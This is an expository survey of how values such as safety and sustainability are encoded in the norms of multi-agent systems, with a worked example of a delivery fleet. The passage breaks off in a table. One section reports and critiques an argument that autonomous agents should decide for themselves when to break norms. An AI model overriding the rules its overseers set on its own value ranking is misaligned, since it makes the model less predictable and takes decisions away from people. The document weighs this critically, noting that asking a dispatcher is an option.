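# Social values in the norms of multi-agent systems: how sustainability, safety and other values are encoded and traded off

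## Norms, values and value-sensitive design

A multi-agent system is a group of agents acting in a shared environment. An agent is a program, robot or person that chooses its own actions. Examples include trading programs on an electronic market, and delivery robots and pedestrians on a city street. Because no single agent controls the others, designers often give the agents norms, an idea borrowed from human societies. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions, and that an agent is able to break. Computer scientists call a system governed by norms a normative multi-agent system.

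People usually adopt norms to promote values, which are abstract standards for judging actions and outcomes as better or worse. Examples of values are safety, environmental sustainability, privacy and fairness. A speed limit is meant to keep people safe, and a ban on idling engines is meant to keep the air clean. Research on values in normative multi-agent systems tries to connect norms to values, so that agents who follow the norms also promote the values behind them. It draws on computer science to explain norms, on social psychology and philosophy to explain values, and on value-sensitive design, a tradition in engineering, for methods of linking the two.

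### Norms and how to impose them

Computer scientists often start from Michael Wooldridge's notion of an agent, which operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It reacts to its environment, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) added norms to this notion. It defines a normative multi-agent system as one that states its norms explicitly, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far agents may change them. Norms are therefore soft constraints, and designers have to plan for violations. Older specifications of computer systems often just ruled out illegal behaviour, which left programmers without instructions for handling it when it occurred.

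The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a grammar, ADICO, that divides a rule into five parts: whom it addresses (attributes), whether they must, may or must not act (deontic operator), the action or result (aim), when and where the rule holds (conditions) and what follows a breach (or else). Van de Poel (2020), in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, illustrates it with a Dutch traffic rule: car drivers / must / drive on the right / in the Netherlands / or the police will fine them. Crawford and Ostrom call a statement without the "or else" a norm, such as the expectation that residents greet their neighbours. Researchers on multi-agent systems also use "norm" for the full rule, including the sanction.

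A designer can impose a norm by regimentation or by enforcement. Under regimentation, the system makes the forbidden action impossible, as gates do in a railway station. Under enforcement, the action stays possible and the system responds afterwards, usually with a sanction such as a fine. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues built both into a small programming language and demonstrated it on a simulated station. The program keeps a list of facts, for instance that a passenger is on the platform and has no ticket. After each action it updates the facts and applies "counts-as" rules, one of which classifies being on the platform without a ticket as a violation. A sanction rule then responds to the violation by adding a new fact, a fine of 10 euros. The ban on boarding the train without a ticket is regimented instead: breaking it would trigger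 a special mark that the language never lets become true, so the program blocks the action.

Regimentation, according to Dastani and colleagues, drastically decreases the agents' autonomy, while enforcement works only if the system can observe the breach. Some actions also cannot be regimented. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), which credits the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, gives the example of a bank whose software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn but cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. The paper adds that a constraint no agent could violate looks more like a physical law than a norm. By the definition above, a fully regimented rule is therefore at best a limiting case of a norm.

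### Values in psychology and philosophy

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out an influential theory of values in 1992, and hundreds of studies had used it by 2012 (Schwartz, 2012). *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as beliefs, tied to feeling, about desirable goals that motivate people to act. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. Unlike norms such as the Dutch traffic rule, which names an action and a place, values hold across situations, so someone who values safety does so on the road, at work and at home. People also rank their values. A value system is a set of values together with their order of importance or numerical weights. Almost any action bears on more than one value, so what a person does depends on the trade-off among the values relevant to the situation.

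Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, where neighbours go together and opposites conflict. Two oppositions organise the circle:

- Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) stands against conservation (security, conformity, tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power, achievement) stands against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz notes that people do pursue opposed values, but only through different acts, at different times and in different settings. The evidence for the theory comes from 82 countries. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, even though most social groups have a similar average order. A designer who built the average value system into a machine would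 therefore misrepresent the priorities of many users.

In this scheme, safety falls under security and the protection of nature under universalism. The two lie in neighbouring rather than opposite quarters of the circle, so a person can care a great deal about both. When they conflict in a multi-agent system, the cause is more likely to be the roads, the vehicles and the available actions than human motivation.

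Schwartz describes what people actually value. Philosophers of technology tend to want a stricter notion, because people sometimes value things that are not valuable (some find it important to treat others differently by race) and fail to value things that are. According to Van de Poel's lecture slides *Design for values*, a property is a value for a thing in some context if having the property gives a pro tanto reason to favour the thing, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. A car's safety gives such a reason, but its being red probably does not. Much of the work on agents pays little attention to the difference between the two notions, which matters most when a designer has to decide whether to accept users' stated priorities.

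### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and colleagues at the University of Washington began to develop value-sensitive design in the late 1980s and early 1990s, within the field of human-computer interaction. They hold that a technology's social effects depend on its design as well as its use, so designers should consider values throughout their work, not only after people complain. Dutch voting computers illustrate the risk of neglecting values during design. In 2007 a judge banned the models then in use because they did not guarantee the secrecy of the vote and nobody could check the count independently.

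Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who has a stake in the technology, which values it affects, what those values mean and where they might conflict. Empirical investigations, such as interviews and surveys, show what stakeholders need and value in practice. Technical investigations examine how existing devices support or hinder a value, or develop new ones that support it. Designers go back and forth between the three. According to *About VSD*, the research group's summary, designers should also distinguish their personal values from those of the stakeholders and from those the technology explicitly supports.

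Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. In one of the group's case studies, large plasma displays in an office served as a "window" onto the world outside. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the displays were installed to improve their well-being. The people who walked through the picture were indirect stakeholders, whose privacy in a public space was at issue.

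A value such as "privacy" or "well-being" is still too vague to build from. Van de Poel (2024), in the handbook chapter *Design for values*, divides the remaining work into two steps. The first, conceptualisation, settles what the value means. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little personal data as it can. If it means control over one's data, the app needs a screen where users decide what to share with whom. The second step, specification, translates the chosen meaning into something that fits the case at hand. For specification, van de Poel had already proposed the values hierarchy in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom.

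His standard example is housing for hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts from one of his lectures. The value of animal welfare leads to the norms that hens should have enough living space and that laying nests should be present. "Enough living space" in turn leads to measurable requirements, such as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area. A designer can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for, tracing the 40 cm height to living space and living space to animal welfare.

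The steps down the hierarchy are not deductions, as later changes to those numbers show. According to the charity Compassion in World Farming (CIWF), EU law has required alternatives to the old battery cages for laying hens since 2012. "Enriched" cages must give each hen 600 cm² of usable space along with a nest, perches and litter, and cage-free systems must give each hen at least 1,111 cm². All three figures are offered in the name of animal welfare, but the value alone does not determine which one to use. Listeners at the lecture objected that someone who cares about hens might refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel granted that the choice of what to design matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. He also suggested that stakeholders who disagree could each draw up their own hierarchy and compare them to see whether they differ over the meaning of a value,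 over a norm or only over a number.

### Where values sit in a system of agents

Van de Poel's 2020 article extends his account of design to systems containing robots and programs that make decisions. Traditional sociotechnical systems, such as an airport or a power grid, consist of technical artifacts, human agents and institutions, by which he means the rules that people uphold through shared expectations. AI systems also contain artificial agents, which act autonomously and adapt to what they encounter, and technical norms, which regulate those agents through computer code. On this account, an institution affects artificial agents only indirectly, because someone must first translate it into a technical norm.

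According to Van de Poel, a technical norm embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and carrying it out tends to promote that value. The same test applies to artifacts. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, although its makers intended it to, and a bread knife does not embody killing, although it can kill. Misuse or bad luck can prevent a system from realising the value it embodies, so one crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe by design.

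A system embodies a value if it furthers that value because of the components designed for it, even if its other components do not embody the value. A designer who wants a safer system can therefore work on the agents, the technical norms or the surrounding institution. Artificial agents can adapt to unforeseen circumstances, but the same ability lets them drift away from the value they began with, which van de Poel calls "disembodying" it. He therefore thinks technical norms may sometimes be the better target, and he considers making some of them unalterable. This would protect the value against drift, but it would also preserve mistakes, for example if a norm of 450 cm² per hen turned out to allow too little space. Institutions shape how people judge the results and what they then change. Whichever part the designer works on, van de Poel wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning such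 systems.

The condition about designers' intentions is open to dispute. A recommender system may steadily push its users into echo chambers although nobody intended it to, and on van de Poel's account it does not embody the disvalue it produces. He concedes that this might seem mistaken, but argues that without the condition every knife would embody killing, and that designers acquire an obligation to redesign once a harm recurs systematically. This justifies his use of the word "embody", but it is less help to someone choosing between two norms, because the echo chambers matter to that choice whether or not the designers intended them.

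### A delivery fleet with three rules

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how these notions fit together. A city runs a fleet of automated delivery vehicles between a depot and a shopping district. The short road passes a school, and the ring road avoids it. The city can give the fleet one of three rules.

| Rule | Route | Energy per trip | Near-misses per 10,000 trips |
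|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always the short road past the school | 2.0 kWh | 8 |
| B | Always the ring road | 3.0 kWh | 2 |
| C | The ring road in school hours only | 2.3 kWh | 3 |

The vehicles are the artificial agents. The dispatchers and customers are direct stakeholders, and the schoolchildren, who never order a parcel, are indirect ones. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, the core of rule C is "delivery vehicles / must / take the ring road / in school hours", but the rule still lacks an "or else". The city could regiment the rule by deleting the short road from the vehicles' maps during those hours, or enforce it by logging every breach and charging the fleet's operator. Deleting the road would prevent breaches more reliably, but it would also keep the vehicles off the short road when an accident has closed the ring road.

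The two columns of numbers are indicators, measurable quantities that stand in for values. Here, kWh per trip stands in for sustainability and near-misses stand in for safety. Each captures only a small part of its value. Van de Poel's values hierarchy for sustainability in the case of fuel crops, for example, includes justice between generations, justice within the present generation and care for nature. Under these it lists requirements about water, fertiliser, biodiversity and farmers' working conditions. Energy per trip would cover only a small part of such a hierarchy.

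Even this small case raises three questions. The first is how to link a rule to a value. A programmer could label rule B "safety", or could run the fleet under each rule and count the near-misses. The two methods may disagree about whether rule B promotes safety.

Another question is what to do when the values favour different rules. Over 10,000 trips, rule B uses 10,000 kWh more than rule A and leads to six fewer near-misses. Sustainability favours A and safety favours B, so the two values conflict unless one overrides the other. Rule C may be a reasonable compromise, but it is best on neither measure. Justifying it would require knowing how much extra energy use is acceptable to prevent one near-miss, which the table does not show.

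Agents' behaviour may not show which value a rule serves. The council may have adopted rule C to protect children, to spare the classrooms noise or to keep the road clear for parents' cars, and the vehicles would drive the same routes in each case.

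## Values as labels on actions and norms

The oldest way to link values to behaviour in a computer model is for a designer who knows the setting to label each action or norm with the values it promotes and those it demotes. For example, a programmer might label the fleet's rule B "safety". The program then reasons from these labels and a ranking of the values, without any measurements.

Researchers at the University of Liverpool labelled actions with values so that an agent can argue about what to do, while a group in Barcelona labelled norms with values so that an authority can choose which norms to adopt.

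### Labels on actions

A designer who wants to label actions first needs a model of what the actions do. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon took theirs from Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek, who had described a system of agents as an "action-based alternating transition system". As Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, set it out, the system has these parts:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state;
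- a finite set of agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a function that gives, for each action, the states in which an agent can perform it;
- a transition function that gives the next state when the agents perform a joint action;
- a set of basic propositions, such as "it is winter", and a function that lists which of them are true in each state.

A joint action consists of one action by each agent, all taken at the same time. The agents need not be cooperating, so two drivers who crash into each other have performed a joint action. The model uses joint actions because no agent determines the outcome alone.

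Atkinson and Bench-Capon add to this a set of values and a function that gives each move from one state to another a sign for each value. The sign is plus if the move promotes the value, minus if it demotes it, and equals if it leaves it unaffected. The labels apply to changes rather than states, so a bank balance of 100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

The labelled system then provides arguments that all follow one scheme: in circumstances R, the agent should do A, because A leads to circumstances S, which realise goal G and so promote value V. For example, a thirsty person in a bar should drink a pint of lager, because it will quench the thirst and make the person happier. The scheme separates goals from values because one goal can promote different values. For someone close to dying of thirst, quenching it promotes survival, and water may be the better choice.

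Such an argument gives a reason that stands until someone challenges it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen "critical questions" that a challenger can ask, in three groups:

- Eight concern how the designer has formulated the problem. Does the action have the stated consequences? Does the goal really serve the value? Is the value a legitimate one?
- Two concern what the agent believes. Are the circumstances as it supposes, and will the other agents do their part of the joint action?
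- Seven concern the choice itself. Is there another way to promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that demotes it, or that demotes some other value?

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a short road that passes a school. One argument for taking it is that it saves energy and so promotes sustainability. Someone who asks about side effects can object that driving past the school makes near-misses more likely and so demotes safety. These arguments conflict, but both may be sound.

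To settle such cases, the Liverpool researchers use a method that Bench-Capon developed for disputes in law and ethics in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). It builds on Dung's theory of argumentation, which treats a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In Dung's theory, an attack succeeds unless some accepted argument rebuts the attacker. Bench-Capon thought this unsuitable for questions about what to do. People who want higher taxes to promote equality and people who want lower taxes to promote enterprise may agree about all the effects and agree that both values are good. They disagree about which value is more important, and neither side has made a mistake that the other could point out.

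Bench-Capon therefore assigns each argument a value and evaluates the debate for an "audience", defined by its ranking of the values. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not prefer Y's value to X's. An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds. The audience accepts a largest possible set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that together defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. Bench-Capon shows that each audience has exactly one such set, and that the set is not empty, if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

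Audiences that rank values in opposite orders can still accept some of the same arguments. Suppose one argument attacks a second, which attacks a third. The first carries the value "red" and the other two carry "blue". An audience that ranks red higher accepts the first and third arguments. For an audience that ranks blue higher, the attack on the second argument fails, so it accepts the first and second. Both accept the first argument, which nothing attacks. People who will never agree on a ranking may therefore still be open to persuasion on particular points.

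### The ant and the grasshopper

In *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon applies this model to Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant spends the summer storing food while the grasshopper sings and plays. In winter the hungry grasshopper asks the ant for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies. The model also fits the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father takes back and feeds a son who has wasted his inheritance.

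Each state in the model records whether the ant and the grasshopper are alive, how much food each has, and whether it is summer or winter. At the start both are alive, neither has stored food, and it is summer. Each animal then works or plays. If both work, both have plenty in winter, feast on what is left when winter ends, and begin again. If both play, both starve. If only the ant works, the grasshopper asks for food and the ant must give or refuse. These moves are labelled with the values life and pleasure, recorded separately for each animal.

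In summer, each animal has four arguments to consider:

- do not play, because playing puts your life at risk;
- work, because working makes a feast possible later, which is a pleasure;
- play, because playing is a pleasure now;
- do not work, because working is unpleasant now.

Suppose each of the two arguments for working attacks both arguments for playing, and vice versa. For an audience that ranks life above pleasure, the argument from risk defeats both arguments for playing and their attacks on it fail, so the animal works. Bench-Capon notes that the risk is large, because an idler survives only if the other animal works and also gives up some of its own pleasure to save the idler.

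An audience that ranks pleasure above life gets no clear result. The argument from risk no longer defeats anything, but the argument from the winter feast and the arguments from summer play still attack each other. All three carry the value of pleasure, so the attacks form a cycle within a single value, a case that Bench-Capon's guarantee excludes. Two positions survive, one for working and one for playing. To choose between them, the animal would have to know whether the feast is a greater pleasure than a summer of play, but a plus sign marks only that an action promotes pleasure, not by how much.

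In winter the ant faces the second choice. Under the original labels, refusing protects the ant's pleasure and giving saves the grasshopper's life. An ant that ranked its own pleasure above another's life would refuse, but Bench-Capon considers this selfish rather than moral. He and Atkinson had earlier proposed that a moral agent does not put its own lesser values above more important values of others, and by that standard the ant should give.

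Bench-Capon recovers the lesson of the fable with an additional label, under which refusing promotes justice because the grasshopper chose to be idle and wants to live off the ant's work. If the ant ranks justice above the grasshopper's life, it refuses. The refusal also punishes a breach of the norm "it is forbidden to play". Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish them. He therefore adds a second norm, that it is forbidden to give food.

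To recover the lesson of the parable, he labels giving with mercy and ranks mercy above justice. Because the son repents and the father expects him to work in future, the second norm could become "it is allowed to give food only once". Each state in the model then needs an extra entry to record earlier violations.

The method reproduces two opposite lessons from the same states and actions by adding a label and a suitable ranking for each. It helps explain why people who accept either lesson reason as they do, but it gives an undecided person no reason to prefer justice to mercy.

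### When an agent should break a norm

In the fable, values justify norms. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that agents also need values in order to know when to ignore norms. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents such as self-driving cars act in open settings, where designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. A norm exists to serve some value. In an unforeseen situation, obeying the norm may demote that value, or another that matters more.
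3. Regimentation and sanctions, the two usual ways to impose norms, both handle such situations badly.
4. Written exceptions do not solve the problem, because nobody can list all of them in advance.
5. Agents must therefore be able to break norms when this is appropriate, and they cannot tell when it is appropriate from the norms alone.
6. Values and a ranking of them supply the further reasons that agents need.

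The bollards at the entrance to a park illustrate the second and third steps. They keep vehicles out so that people in the park are safe, but they also keep out the ambulance when someone has a heart attack inside. A fine would not physically block the ambulance, but it discourages justified breaches as well as unjustified ones. An authority can waive the fine if it agrees that the breach was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil observe that it often does not agree, and mention Gandhi and Mandela.

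Their main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left. A driver finds a stationary obstacle ahead while another car approaches from the opposite direction. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The relevant values are each driver's progress, each driver's safety and the safety of pedestrians. If the first driver continues or only slows down, the car hits the obstacle. Stopping is safe but ends the driver's progress. Changing lane breaks the rule and causes a head-on collision unless the other car gives way. If no car is approaching, changing lane lets the driver make progress without endangering anyone. Mounting the pavement also breaks the rule and could injure pedestrians. An agent can therefore use the labels to decide how to break the norm as well as whether to break it.

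The first four steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is hasty, because even if somebody should set a norm aside, it does not follow that the agent should decide to do so. The park could have a removable bollard and a keeper with a key. A delivery vehicle that finds the ring road closed during school hours could stop and ask a dispatcher whether to take the short road. These arrangements fail when there is no time to ask, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road, so the argument is strongest for urgent decisions.

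A more general objection is that an agent free to override norms is less predictable. Norms are useful partly because they let agents predict one another's behaviour. Drivers keep left, for instance, because they expect others to do the same. In the traffic example, a driver who pulls out and hopes that the approaching car will stop is relying on the other driver to be less reckless. If the other driver ranks progress just as highly and has the same hope, they collide.

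Knowing an agent's ranking of values would help others predict when it will break a rule, but they would also need to know its labels and its beliefs about the situation. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that some diversity of rankings may be useful because it lets agents fill different social roles, though this diversity makes prediction even harder.

A better reply is that strict obedience can also be surprising. Drivers cross into the other lane to pass parked cars on almost every journey, and other drivers expect it. A car that waited behind a parked van until the owner came back would disrupt traffic more than one that went around it. Bench-Capon and Modgil also quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that wise people think hard about a new moral problem and then keep the answer as a principle for similar cases. On this view, a justified breach becomes a recognised exception that others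 can learn to expect. The objection still applies to the first breach of its kind, when other agents are nearby and depend on the rule. In that case, an agent that can stop safely has good reason to do so.

The argument also requires the agent's ranking of values to be acceptable to the people around it. Bench-Capon and Modgil would derive rankings from court decisions, which often depend on which value a judge prefers, and from the stories a culture uses to teach its morals. The fable and the parable show that such stories can imply different rankings.

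### Labels on norms

So far the labels have helped an agent to decide what to do, with or against the norms it has been given. Someone must also decide which norms to adopt. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, start from an authority that has more proposals than it can assess by hand. Madrid's website for public participation, for example, was hosting over two thousand. Their norms have three parts: an obligation, permission or prohibition; the agents it addresses; and an action. Two norms can be related in three ways:

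- They are exclusive if they cannot be in force together.
- They are substitutable if they do the same job, so that one of them is enough.
- One is more general than the other if it covers everything the other covers, as a duty for all passengers covers a duty for local passengers.

A set of norms is "sound" if it contains no exclusive pair and no redundancy, such as two substitutes or a norm together with a more general version of it. Among the sound sets, the authority looks for the one that best combines representing as many of the proposed norms as possible, keeping the cost low and within a budget, and supporting the values that society ranks highest.

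Only the last aim involves labels. The designer lists the values that each norm supports, and society supplies a strict ranking. The least important value receives a utility of 1, and every other value receives 1 plus the sum of the utilities of all the values below it. Four values would receive 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each outweighs all the lower ones together. The value support of a norm is the sum of the utilities of the values it supports, and the value support of a set is the sum over its norms. For any non-empty set of norms Ω, the quantity to maximise is

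$$w_r\,\frac{R(\Omega)}{R_{\max}} \;+\; w_c\left(1-\frac{C(\Omega)}{b}\right) \;+\; w_v\,\frac{V(\Omega)}{V_{\max}}$$

Here R is the representation of the set, C its cost, V its value support and b the budget. Dividing R, C and V by R_max, b and V_max respectively puts them on similar scales. The authority chooses the weights, which add up to 1. The program gives each norm a variable that equals 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 otherwise. For an exclusive pair, it requires the two variables to add up to at most 1, and similar inequalities rule out redundancy.

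Standard software can solve the resulting problem, although it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) reports 27,000 tests without values on an ordinary desktop computer, in which the hardest cases with 5,000 norms took about 280 seconds. In a further series with 5,000 norms, randomly assigned values raised the median time from 199 to 227 seconds. The researchers had public consultations in mind, such as a French website that had collected 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

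Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the method with border control at an airport:

| Norm | Content | Value supported |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | All passengers may cross the border freely | Free movement |
| n2 | All passengers must register their passports | Safety |
| n3 | All passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| n4 | Local passengers must fill in a form | Safety |
| n5 | Visitors must fill in a form | Safety |

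Norm n1 excludes n2 and n3, n2 and n3 are substitutes, and n3 is more general than n4 and n5. Society ranks free movement above safety, so free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has a utility of 1. If only values count, the sets {n1, n4} and {n1, n5} tie for the best score, which is 3.

Both results are odd because everyone may cross without formalities, yet one group has to fill in a form. The program permits this because the authors declared n1 exclusive with the form for everybody but not with the forms for locals or visitors. In a later version, they declared free crossing exclusive with every other norm. The calculation was correct in both cases, but its result depended on relations that a person had to notice and enter.

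A cost can also contain a hidden value judgement. In another run, the authors ignore values and give representation and cost equal weight, with a budget of 5. The program selects only free crossing, which costs nothing. They then raise its cost to 6, because an unchecked border might lead to political trouble with neighbouring countries. On one of their two measures of representation, the program now selects passport registration. The authors could equally have treated good relations with neighbours as a value and ranked it with the others. Treating it as a cost above the budget excludes free crossing however the values are ranked.

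### From sums to rankings

In the 2018 version, Serramia and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with rates from −1, for a norm that totally demotes a value, to 1, for a norm that totally promotes it. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) dropped the rates in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. They argue that decision makers can say whether a norm promotes a value but find it hard to say by how much, and that turning such judgements into numbers risks introducing errors and bias.

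They also found a flaw in how the older method sums utilities. Their new airport example has one norm for free movement and six for safety, including a passport check, a security check and a customs form. Society again prefers free movement, but the older method selects these three safety norms because their utilities total 3, while free crossing has a utility of 2. The method sets utilities so that lower values cannot together outweigh a higher one, but several norms with the same lower value still can.

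The new method compares sets of norms roughly as a dictionary orders words. It first ranks individual norms by the values they promote and groups those of equal rank into classes. It then counts each set's norms in each class, starting from the top, and prefers the set with more norms in the first class where the counts differ. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and the three safety norms have (0, 3), so the method chooses free crossing. Serramia and colleagues prove that ordinary optimisation software can find the same set if it gives each norm a suitable weight, in this case 7 for free crossing and 1 for each safety norm. The method no longer considers costs or representation.

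This respects the ranking but makes it absolute, so no number of safety norms can outweigh one norm for free movement. A society that only slightly prefers free movement gets the same border norms as one that hardly cares about safety.

Within a class, only the number of norms matters. The authors report that if society puts safety first, the best set contains an identity or passport check, the security check and the customs form for everybody. But under their formulas, a set that requires the form only from foreigners does equally well, because each version of the form counts as one safety norm regardless of how many people it covers.

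### The fleet with labels

The invented delivery fleet shows both why labels are appealing and what they leave out. Suppose the city labels rule A (always the short road) "sustainability" and rule B (always the ring road) "safety", and the rules are mutually exclusive. If the city ranks sustainability first, rule A has a utility of 2 and rule B a utility of 1, so A is chosen; if it ranks safety first, B is chosen. The dictionary method and a debate between one argument for each rule give the same results. The council only has to say which value matters more, and it can explain its decision to residents in a sentence.

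This decision did not depend on any of the fleet's figures. The labels would be the same if rule B led to 7 near-misses per 10,000 trips instead of 2, only one fewer than rule A. A council that puts safety first would then accept an extra 10,000 kWh to prevent one near-miss, and the method would not alert it to the change.

Labels work less well for rule C, the ring road in school hours only. It comes close to the better rule on each measure, so a designer might reasonably label it with both values. The 2017 method then gives it a utility of 3, and it wins whichever value ranks first, simply because it has two labels. The 2020 method does not allow this labelling. Serramia and colleagues require that mutually exclusive norms share no values, and rule C excludes both A, which already has sustainability, and B, which already has safety. Rule C is left with no value to support, so it drops out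 before the ranking is applied. The rates in the 2018 version could place C between the other two, but somebody would have to choose them.

Labels on actions have the same defect. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) object that the transition system cannot represent a value as already satisfied well enough. For example, one beer may promote happiness, but eight lead to a hangover. They acknowledge that an extended version distinguishes values of which more is always better from those of which there can be enough, but they find it very complex. They also object that a label applies to a whole change of state, so it does not show which part of the change justifies it.

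Atkinson and Bench-Capon had conceded much of this second point in *States, Goals and Values*, since their original labels were not justified by what a move changes. They replace the labels with rules that connect values to goals. A rule might be that a move promotes happiness if the agent was thirsty before it and not after. Agents can accept different rules, which makes their disagreement about a label explicit.

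Someone still has to supply the rules. In another version of the fable, Bench-Capon and Modgil suppose that the ant enjoyed the grasshopper's singing all summer. Food in winter is then payment for a service, so the justice label belongs on giving food rather than refusing it, although the ant has the same two options as before. Deciding which description is right is a separate problem. The city could derive labels for the fleet from recorded energy use and near-misses, but it would then have little reason to reduce those figures to plus and minus signs.

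## Values as measures of outcomes

A designer can use measurements directly instead of reducing them to plus and minus signs. A value is then a function that scores states of the world, and a norm promotes the value if it leads to states with better scores. The designer decides how to measure safety, runs or simulates the system under a ring-road rule, and looks at the result, so nobody has to declare beforehand that the rule is a safety rule.

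Researchers who choose norms based on values often start from a function that gives each norm's effect on each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* observes that they rarely formalise where this function comes from, and names one exception, a definition by Carles Sierra and colleagues.

### Alignment as average improvement

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, build their definition from four parts:

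- The world consists of states, actions and transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another through an action.
- A norm changes the transitions. In a world without taxes, receiving a salary adds the full amount to a person's money. A norm that imposes a 20% income tax replaces this with a transition that adds 80% of the salary.
- A value is a preference between states. For an agent and a value v, the number Prf(s, s′) lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s by that value.
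- The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference gained per transition, over all the paths that the norm allows. A path is a chain of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended.

As a formula, with P standing for the set of paths in the world as norm n has changed it:

$$\mathrm{Algn}(n,v)=\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\;\sum_{(s,s')\in p}\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')}{\sum_{p\in P}\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

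A designer compares two norms by subtracting one norm's alignment from the other's, which gives their relative alignment. Real systems have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose averaging over a random sample of paths of a fixed length.

In an invented example, a lake's fish stock can be full, half or empty, and a designer who cares about sustainability scores these states 1, 0.5 and 0. The preference for one state over another is the difference between their scores. Each season the fishers either fish or rest. Fishing reduces the stock from full to half, or from half to empty. Resting keeps a full stock full and restores a half stock to full, but an empty stock stays empty. The lake starts full, and the designer looks two seasons ahead.

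| Path | Gain in season 1 | Gain in season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| full → half → empty | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| full → half → full | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| full → full → half | 0 | −0.5 |
| full → full → full | 0 | 0 |

Without any norm, the gains add up to −1.5 over eight transitions, an average of −0.19. A norm against fishing a half-full lake removes the first path. The gains on the other three add up to −0.5 over six transitions, an average of −0.08. The norm's alignment relative to having no norm is therefore about 0.10.

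Both averages are negative because the lake starts in its best state and can only get worse. Even a total ban on fishing would score at most 0. When a norm protects something already good, comparing its alignment with that of other norms is therefore more informative than checking whether it is positive or negative.

Gains and losses along a path also cancel out, leaving only the difference between its first and last states. A lake whose fish stock drops to half and then recovers scores the same as one that nobody fished. This happens whenever the preference is a difference between two scores. Sierra and colleagues suggest that a designer who dislikes such swings could take the variance into account or give some states extra weight.

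More seriously, the average treats all transitions as equally likely, which Sierra and colleagues accept is unrealistic. Suppose the fishers fish whenever they are allowed to. Without the norm, they empty the lake, for an average of −0.5. With the norm, they fish once and then rest, for an average of 0. The norm's advantage is then 0.5, almost five times the earlier figure. If the fishers always rested even without the norm, the advantage would be 0.

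Sierra and colleagues' own test adds the question of what the value means. Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each either cooperates or defects. Both get 6 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The three norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from gains of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The researchers sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, with four formulas for "equality":

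- One formula compares the players' accumulated gains. By this measure the incremental tax did best whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because it shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion.
- Two formulas mix equality with the player's own gain. They ranked all three norms equal, except that the incremental tax did best when the opponent always defected.
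- The last formula counts only the player's own gain. By this measure neither tax ever beat having no tax.

When both players moved at random, the researchers found no difference between the norms under any formula.

### A tax game

Once alignment has a numerical score, a designer can search for high-scoring norms instead of only comparing those already proposed. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) does this for an artificial society that collects and redistributes taxes. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) extends the analysis.

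The society has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. In every round the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying. The others always pay. Four norms govern each round:

| Norm | What it sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The share of their wealth that members of each group pay | 0–100% for each group |
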